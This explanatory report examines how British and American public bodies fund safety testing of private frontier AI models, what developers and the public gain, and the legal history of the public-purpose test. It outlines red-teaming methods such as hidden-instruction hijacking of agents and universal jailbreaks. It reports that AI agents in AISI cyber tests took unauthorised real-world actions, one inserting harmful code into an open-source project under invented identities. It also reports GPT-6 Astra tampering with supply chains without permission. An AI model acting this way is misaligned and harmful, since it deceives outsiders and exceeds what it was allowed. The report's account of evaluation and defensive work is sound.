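# Public funding of safety testing of privately owned AI models, and the public-purpose test for spending

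## How is public money spent on testing privately owned AI models?

Since 2023, governments have used public money to test AI models that belong to private companies. Britain and the United States have the best-documented programmes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers, the companies that train and own them, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

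The developer usually pays nothing for a government test but gains something from it, so people dispute whether the spending serves a public purpose. Spending has a public purpose when it is meant to meet a need of the general population, such as a warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The same test can easily also produce a private benefit for the model's owner, such as expert findings it did not buy or the chance to tell customers that a government has looked at its product.

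British and American officials describe the public purpose of testing differently. When the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, he gave national security and the protection of citizens from crime as the reasons for its work, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). American officials cite both security and commerce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigns CAISI to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, serve as the industry's main point of contact in government, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST's budget request for fiscal 2027 lists global adoption of American AI and "technological and marketplace dominance" among the aims of CAISI's extra money. Those aims could support an argument that the tests mainly serve the developers,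 although the same request also names cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. CAISI built one for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file storage. According to NIST (2026), the staff replicated the Google Workspace office suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. They could then measure how easily an attacker hijacks the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document.

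In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. CAISI has automated part of this with an evolutionary search, which generates attacks, keeps the ones that work best and varies them. The system measures how much of this effort each model withstands. This is useful because fixed security benchmarks often overstate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

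An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's practices meet a stated standard or its own published commitments. If a developer had promised to test before release whether each new model could help with biological weapons, an auditor would ask for the records, compare their dates with the release date and question the people who ran the tests. AISI and CAISI do evaluations and red-teaming, but neither has the legal power to impose an audit.

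### Four routes from the treasury to the test

AISI and CAISI mostly have government staff run the tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy, take part through a joint taskforce that CAISI chairs. Their salaries come out of other budgets, so CAISI's own budget understates federal spending on these tests.

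Governments can also pay outsiders. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced AISI's £5 million fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000 a project. By February 2026, AISI's Alignment Project was funding 60 outside projects from a pot of £27 million, to which partner organisations contributed. These grants pay for general research on AI security and safety rather than for tests of one company's model. CAISI has agreements with outside evaluators such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, but NIST lists only access to private benchmarks and data under them and mentions no fee. The fiscal 2027 request would increase CAISI's funding by $16 million, of which NIST puts about $3 million under research and development contracts and another $2.1 million under services from non-federal suppliers.

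A government could instead subsidise the developer's own testing or audit. No British or American programme appears to do this for a frontier model. The closest is Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination in AI. The gap matters because a subsidy to the developer would be the easiest of the four approaches to attack as a gift.

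The remaining route is to provide tools, computing or laboratories. AISI's software for running evaluations, Inspect, and CAISI's improved code for its hijacking test are free for any developer to use. CAISI's agreements also allow for testing in classified environments, which a company could hardly set up alone. AISI itself uses public computing, and reports priority access to a national programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its budget.

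### What AISI and CAISI have to spend

AISI has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The government's research budget for 2026/27 to 2029/30 allots it £240 million, an average of £60 million a year, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. On 24 October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the coverage did not specify the period.

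Congress gives CAISI far less than AISI receives. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, it appropriated $1.85 billion to NIST. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the accompanying directions, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, raises its funding to about $15 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times.

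For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation from NIST's budget office (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gave the total as $28 million. The increase would pay for 34 new positions and raise the target for published test reports in 2027 from four to eight. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft bill.

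The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for a larger CAISI, estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The institute added up the costs of a list of tasks, so the total depends on which tasks are included. The larger estimate includes $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations, and $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Much of the $24.6 million goes on tests that can be reused for years on many models, so no single developer causes the expense.

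### What a serious evaluation costs

Neither institute publishes a price per test. The best public evidence is *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures cost in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators normally cap the tokens a model may use on a task, and AISI raised the caps to see what changed.

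About 8% of the tasks in AISI's own suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed one simulated network attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

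A low-budget test can therefore badly understate how dangerous a model is. The effect varies by subject. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind the briefing, found much smaller gains in software engineering than in cybersecurity and mathematics.

The cost of the tokens used in testing can be roughly estimated by assuming a price of $5 per million. AISI used 78 cyber tasks when it compared tokens with human working time. If a model tried each task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it would use at most just under 2 billion tokens, costing about $10,000. With a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, it would use at most 39 billion, costing about $195,000. Both amounts are less than the roughly $350,000 a year that IFP allows for one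 technical employee with overheads.

People are the main expense for now. The IFP estimate sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million of the $84 million. That could change, because AISI finds that the tokens a model needs rise nearly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, and that a week of human work corresponds to billions of tokens per attempt. If AISI is right that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", spending on computing will grow.

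### What the developer supplies, and who sees the results

The developer mainly contributes access. It lets testers use the model before release, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards, and waives the terms of service that would otherwise forbid them to attack it. AISI also reports having privileged access to companies' development methods. The developer's staff spend time on meetings and technical support, although nobody publishes how much.

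No public source appears to show a developer paying AISI or CAISI for a test. NIST's summary of the terms covers access, confidentiality and the waiver but does not mention payment in either direction, which has some legal weight because NIST has a duty to charge for certain services. It is also unclear who pays for the tokens when government testers run a company's model on the company's own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms promised credits worth £200 million to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, but that commitment is separate from AISI's testing.

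CAISI gives its results to the developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards, and passes findings to the national-security agencies. The public sees only what the testers or developers choose to publish. AISI issues its own reports, and developers include some findings in the documents they release with a new model. Transformer noted that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

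CAISI also published its model assessments until June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop while they implemented a new executive order, as the Wall Street Journal reported in a story that the Hindustan Times also ran, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Internal testing continued. Senator Ted Budd protested in a letter of 26 June, *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), and pointed out that the order lets the director of the NSA decide when developers and researchers may see the results of a new classified testing process. Developers gain little from findings they never see, but if taxpayers can't see the findings either, they have to take the public benefit on trust. Secrecy also seems inconsistent with a budget request that measures CAISI's success by its published reports.

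### How voluntary the testing is

AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with companies and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026.

British taxpayers fund AISI, but Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so foreign companies and a foreign government can decide which models the institute tests. Reports appeared in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI disclosed in a letter that month that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported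 that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had confirmed on 12 October that AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

On paper, the American system is voluntary as well. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reported that the order also says the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

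Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain its approval before any foreign national used two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The department used export control law, which restricts transfers of sensitive technology abroad. Lawfare described this as the first enforcement of that law to control access to an AI model.

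Critics on the right and the left drew much the same conclusion. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, called the directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. The progressive Center for American Progress sees an emerging system that is called "voluntary" but amounts to licensing in practice.

The licensing label describes the pressure on developers better than it describes the testing. A licensing system normally has a published standard and an examiner whose verdict decides the matter, and the June episode had neither. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Still, a developer that has watched a rival take two new models off the market overnight has a strong reason to volunteer for the next test. If a company needs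 government goodwill to keep a model on sale, a free test may be worth much more to it than the resulting list of bugs.

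## What do the developer and the public each gain from a government test?

A developer has its own reasons to test a model. If the model leaks a customer's files or explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the company may lose sales, face lawsuits and have to withdraw the model temporarily, as Anthropic had to in June 2026. The economic case for government testing is that a company acting on these reasons alone would test less than the public would want and share less of what it learned.

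### Why a developer left alone would test too little

Some of the harm from an AI model falls on people who never bought it. Economists call this an externality. When a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss and the developer bears little. In an invented example, another month of testing would cost a developer $500,000 and would, on average, prevent $200,000 in losses to the developer and $5 million in losses to everyone else. A company that counts only its own losses would skip the month, even though the testing is worth about ten times what it costs.

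Knowledge about a model's dangers becomes what economists call a public good, like street lighting, but only when somebody shares it. Many people can then use it at once without using it up, and nobody can easily make them pay for it. If a test shows that a new model can break into poorly defended company networks, every organisation with such a network can act on the finding. The developer can't easily charge them all for it, and may prefer that they never hear of it.

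Neither argument depends on testing being expensive. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put the cost of a high-quality set of pre-release tests at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. Serious tests have become more expensive since, but a company on that scale doesn't skip them to save money. It is more likely to skip them because a rival is about to launch, because it would rather not know the answer, or because the benefit would go to other people, as with a warning to hospitals or a comparison of competing products. Public testing should add most in those cases. The arguments also leave open who should pay, since a legislature could order developers to do the extra testing at their own expense.

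### What the developer gains

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and AISI, and these accounts are the best evidence on this question. Companies tend to praise their partners, so the praise should carry less weight, but both companies also admitted to flaws in widely used products.

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, which worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws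 within one business day.

AISI's work for OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make a biological weapon. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would probe it again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes or changes in policy enforcement, and others to further training of OpenAI's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

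Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its own classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers developed a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. The testers also built a system that improves its own attacks step by step, and Anthropic was using one of the results to strengthen its defences.

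Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. It also reports that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain malicious requests. The companies' own engineers surely account for much of that difference, so it does not measure AISI's contribution.

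How much the developer and the public each gain from a fix depends on the flaw. The hole in ChatGPT Agent threatened OpenAI's own customers, who would soon abandon a product that let strangers into their accounts. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to find it, and companies routinely pay security firms to find such flaws. Most of the people a biological weapon would kill contribute little or nothing to OpenAI's revenue, and a safeguard against such weapons attracts few subscribers. AISI's biological testing therefore fits the textbook case of an externality much better than CAISI's work on the agent, although both gave OpenAI a list of bugs.

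The developer also gets the work of skilled testers whom it would probably have to pay several times what the British taxpayer does. AISI pays its staff, senior leaders aside, up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Developers contribute some work too. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI's tests, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

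Some of the expertise a developer gains from a government test cannot be bought. A company can hire hackers and biologists, but much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question about nuclear weapons is classified. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects such questions. It now runs the classifier on Claude's traffic, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The company promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, so that competitors could build the same thing with NNSA. Sharing matters for any flaw that several models have in common, because a tester who tells only one developer leaves the others' users exposed.

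A government test can also give the developer credibility. OpenAI listed increased adoption of AI among the results of its work with the two institutes, and said outside analysis builds trust in its systems. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in mid-2026, it told customers that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Advertising alone could not have given Anthropic a government endorsement to cite, though its effect on sales is unclear. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. Wary people may well want independent tests, but the survey doesn't show that a government test would change their minds.

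Even an alarming result can help to sell a model. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. A bank that wants to find holes in its own software also has reason to buy a model that a government test found to be better than any other at attacking networks.

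Finally, a test can make it easier to release a model. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do the same things, but it trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested it, and the government lifted the order. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's verdict, so it is hard to say how much the test influenced the decision. The company evidently valued such tests, since in the same announcement it offered the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside the testers and a "significant compute allocation".

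OpenAI has also asked for more testing, arguing in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the evaluation of the most advanced systems as part of a single national regime. One federal examiner would presumably suit the company better than a different one in each state.

The private gain is limited, however. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a prior AISI test, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If British testing had been worth a great deal to Anthropic, the company would have tried hard to keep it. American testing matters more to a developer because the American government can take its product off the market.

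### What the public gains

AISI's findings on Mythos Preview are the best example of information the public could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic had not released the model, so outsiders mostly had to rely on the company's word about how dangerous it was, and security experts disagreed. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

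Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level. The institute also tested the model on a 20-hour simulated network attack, which takes over a company's systems in 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

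AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. The owners of badly defended networks, who are the outsiders in the externality argument, got this warning for free.

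Repeated tests also show trends. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models went well beyond the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A developer could measure its own products this way but would have trouble measuring its competitors' unreleased ones.

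Some published findings are plainly unwelcome to the developer and unlikely to help it market its models. On 28 September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model tampered with software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

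CAISI also tests Chinese models without a request from the developer. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so many businesses had a use for these results.

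In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their assessment a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for making its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) free to download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed it once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials had halted CAISI's publications in June, but the halt evidently did not apply to this one.

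These tests give the tested company neither a confidential list of bugs nor an endorsement, but they do benefit its private rivals. Announcing the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". NIST also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, which is useful to buyers but unrelated to safety. The objection that public money should not advertise private products applies more strongly to that price comparison than to most of CAISI's confidential work.

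Free tools reach more people than any single report. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use AISI's testing tool, Inspect. They think it could become a common standard that cuts costs for new testing firms. AISI has since released optstop, a program that keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise. Developers and their critics can both use these tools without signing an agreement.

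Officials use the findings too. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, ministers say the results will inform policy and already feed into daily dealings with AI companies and national security partners. In the United States, CAISI has agreed to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI through a government platform called USAi, according to NIST. Because the government is the customer there, its reasons for testing are hard to dispute. Claims of wider benefits need more caution. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton's case for AISI includes diplomatic leverage and a supply of talent for British start-ups, but the writer discloses running a company that would profit from the next such programme.

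There is good evidence that government tests have led to better safeguards, but little evidence that they have changed releases in bigger ways. Anthropic says government testers found weaknesses in its classifiers before it deployed them, and OpenAI reworked its biological safeguards through two launches. Neither company reports delaying a launch because of a government finding. Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview, and the order against Fable 5 began with research by Amazon. Hatheway argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That seems right, although improving a safeguard before millions of people use the product is a kind of consequence.

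The tests themselves also pose a risk to the public. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the exercise. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that all but two involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using made-up identities to win over its maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards to measure their full ability.

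The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and reassessed how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. A private laboratory running the same tests would have put outsiders in the same danger, and might not have disclosed it.

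### Who sees the findings

The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. It also reported that AISI has no regulatory power and that its researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their top models. AISI, however, claims privileged access to developers' methods. The developers' accounts suggest how both could be true. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the testers prototype safeguards, versions of models without guardrails, internal policies and live data from the monitoring systems. Nearly all of this concerns how a company defends a finished model rather than how it made the model. AISI is therefore well placed to help a developer repair a product, but poorly placed to tell the public whether the developer builds its models responsibly.

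Even this access depends on the US government's goodwill. After the White House's reported request in September 2026, AISI waited 17 days to regain access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

Secrecy may itself protect the public, despite the complaints about it. Reporters from the New York Times watched four AISI experts coax a chatbot into giving instructions for making a biological weapon, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. Naming it would have told malicious readers which one to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits safeguard details that attackers could use. It also omits the names of outside software that the model broke into, because some copies may remain unpatched. A fix makes a weapon's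 potential victims safer whether or not they read about it, and national-security agencies can act on unpublished findings.

This reply is a convincing reason to keep test methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding results. Attack instructions should stay secret, and the name of a product with an unfixed flaw should stay secret for a time. Once the flaw is fixed, the case for secrecy weakens quickly. NIST's page on Kimi K3 gives success rates without instructions, and OpenAI described the ChatGPT Agent flaws in outline after fixing them. Customers who know only that "a chatbot" failed can't avoid it, so they put no pressure on the company that made it.

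The US government has withheld some information about AI testing for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release, but the results sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership was indecisive. The article argues that businesses and allied governments will see any restriction on Chinese models as arbitrary unless Washington publishes its evidence. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has also declined to publish its security framework for AI, and that prominent organisations on the left and the right jointly asked for its release. A testing framework contains no exploits, so the argument that secrecy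 protects against attackers hardly applies to it.

### What shifts the balance

Whether the developer or the public gains more from a test depends mostly on who asked for it, who sees the report, whether the test can change a release, and whether the developer would have done the work anyway. These factors vary widely even among tests by the same two institutes.

| Test | Who asked for it | Who saw the result | Could it change the release? | Would the developer have done it anyway? |
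|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | OpenAI and CAISI together | OpenAI; the public in outline, after the fix | Only by prompting repairs | Probably, in some form |
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, from May 2025 | OpenAI and AISI together | OpenAI; the public in outline, months later | Yes, the safeguards | In part |
| AISI on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI, with Anthropic's agreement | Everyone, within a week | Anthropic had already held the model back | Not as an independent check |
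| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | The US government | Everyone | No, the models were already out | Very unlikely |
| CAISI on Fable 5's new safeguards, June 2026 | Needed after a government order | Anthropic and the government | Yes, the model's return | Not with the same authority |

A government that chooses which models to test can select them by risk, whereas a developer will naturally offer the product it is about to launch. Voluntary agreements combine the two motives, and officials have been open about this. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the purpose as both giving governments a better understanding of AI's risks and helping leading developers strengthen their systems. When the American institute announced its first agreements in August 2024, it said it planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback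 on safety improvements, according to NIST.

What the public learns from a government test depends partly on who writes the public report. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the testing in September 2025, AISI and NIST (2025) both published short notices that sent readers to the companies' websites. Taxpayers had paid the testers but learned the results from the companies, which chose what to include. By contrast, the institutes published their own assessments of Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, including the sample sizes and caveats.

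Timing largely determines whether a test can affect a release. Ticong points out that a later review can still find problems, but it comes too late for the developer to change its safeguards before launch. Timing matters more for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. Moonshot did not have to respond to the Kimi K3 results, so their value came from what other people did with them.

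The hardest of the four to judge is what the developer would have done by itself. Economists use "additionality" for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money. Besides AISI's testing, OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing inside and outside the company. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used SecureBio, a nonprofit, to test biological abilities and Irregular, a security company, to test cyber abilities. Both are among the government testers' main subjects. Anthropic pays outside researchers for bugs through public programmes, and says these bring in many varied reports while specialist teams find the subtler attacks. A government test that repeats this work saves the developer some money and gives the public very little.

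Government testers repeatedly found flaws that the companies had missed. OpenAI says that outside analysis helps it spot problems it might otherwise overlook, and Anthropic presumably did not know about the weakness that led it to restructure its safeguards. But the testers also had help that criminals would not get. OpenAI let AISI see its monitoring system's reasoning and the details of its safeguards, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI says some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to find without that access. The public gains most when companies fix flaws that an attacker could have found unaided, and OpenAI has not said how many of the reports described such flaws.

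## What is a public-purpose test, and how strict is it?

A public-purpose test is a legal rule that lets a government spend public money only to serve the public. Private parties may benefit, as OpenAI did from AISI's reports, provided that benefiting them is not the reason for the spending. In the United States the rule comes mainly from state constitutions, and judges usually apply it when a taxpayer sues to stop a payment. Most state judges now apply it so leniently that governments nearly always win, though a few states are much stricter. Federal judges hardly apply it at all.

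The state rules bind states, counties and cities, so they would apply to a state that opened its own laboratory for testing AI models, but not to CAISI, which spends federal money. They still matter because state judges have argued for more than 170 years about when a company's gain makes public spending improper.

### Canals, railways and unpaid debts

The rule grew out of a debt crisis. *The Death of Public Purpose (and How to Prevent It)* (Libgober, 2016) describes how states in the 1830s sold bonds to build canals or buy shares in banks and railways, planning to repay the bondholders from tolls and dividends. The projects seemed to cost taxpayers nothing. Between 1830 and 1837 the states' debts rose from about $26 million to more than $140 million, roughly as much as the national debts of Russia, Prussia and the Netherlands combined.

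The arrangement worked only while the projects earned money. After the financial panics of 1837 and 1839, banks failed, construction stopped and land prices collapsed. By the end of 1842, eight states and the Territory of Florida had stopped paying their lenders. New York had lent its credit to private railway companies, promising to pay their debts if they could not, and it had to pay when they failed. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Bordeleau v State of New York* (2011), such loans accounted for more than three-fifths of the state's debt by 1845.

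Voters in twenty states responded by adding new limits on public debt to their constitutions between 1840 and 1860. Some forbade the state to lend its credit to companies or buy their shares, and others required a special election before the state could borrow. But many judges held that the limits bound only the state, so counties and towns borrowed for railways instead. Promoters made the towns bid against each other. The New York & Oswego Railroad took a winding route through some fifty communities in search of local aid, and went bankrupt soon after finishing its line in 1873. In 1874 New York extended its ban on loans of credit to cover gifts of money, partly out of concern that the state could not control how recipients spent it.

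Judges meanwhile developed a version of the rule that did not depend on a constitutional clause. In 1853 Pennsylvania's supreme court let Philadelphia buy railway shares, but warned that taking money from taxpayers for a purely private purpose was plunder, not taxation. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge, featured the idea prominently in his treatise on state constitutions, and in 1870 he used it to strike down a town's aid to a railway.

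### Loan Association v. Topeka

The rule became famous through *Loan Association v. Topeka*, a U.S. Supreme Court case about a bridge factory. In 1872 the Kansas legislature allowed cities to encourage manufacturers with grants or bonds. Topeka donated 100 bonds of $1,000 each to the King Wrought-Iron Bridge Manufacturing and Iron-Works Company to set up its workshops there. The Citizens' Savings and Loan Association of Cleveland bought the bonds. Topeka taxed its residents to pay the first instalment of interest but did not pay later ones, and the association sued. The Court ruled for the city by eight votes to one. Lawyers usually date the case to 1874, the year the Court's term began, although the decision came in February 1875.

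Justice Samuel Miller reasoned that a city with no other fund must tax its residents to repay a bond, so the bond is void if the city has no right to levy that tax. A tax, by definition, raises money for public purposes. Miller wrote that taking money from citizens and giving it to a favoured business was "none the less a robbery because it is done under the forms of law". The case therefore depended on whether a bridge factory was a public purpose.

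Miller admitted that the line could be hard to draw. He told judges to look mainly at what governments had customarily taxed for, and to step in only when the violation was clear, as he thought it was here. He reasoned that a factory would do Topeka some good, but so would a shop, an inn or a bank, and a city that could subsidise the manufacturer would have to subsidise most of the businessmen in town.

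Many courts had upheld public aid to railways, and Miller had to explain why such aid was different. He noted that governments had always built and regulated roads, canals and bridges, and that a railway company had public duties that a bridge-maker did not. He did not endorse the railway decisions, and he remarked on their disastrous results. He preferred a recent ruling in Massachusetts, where judges had stopped Boston from lending up to $20 million to landowners whose buildings had burned in the great fire of 1872.

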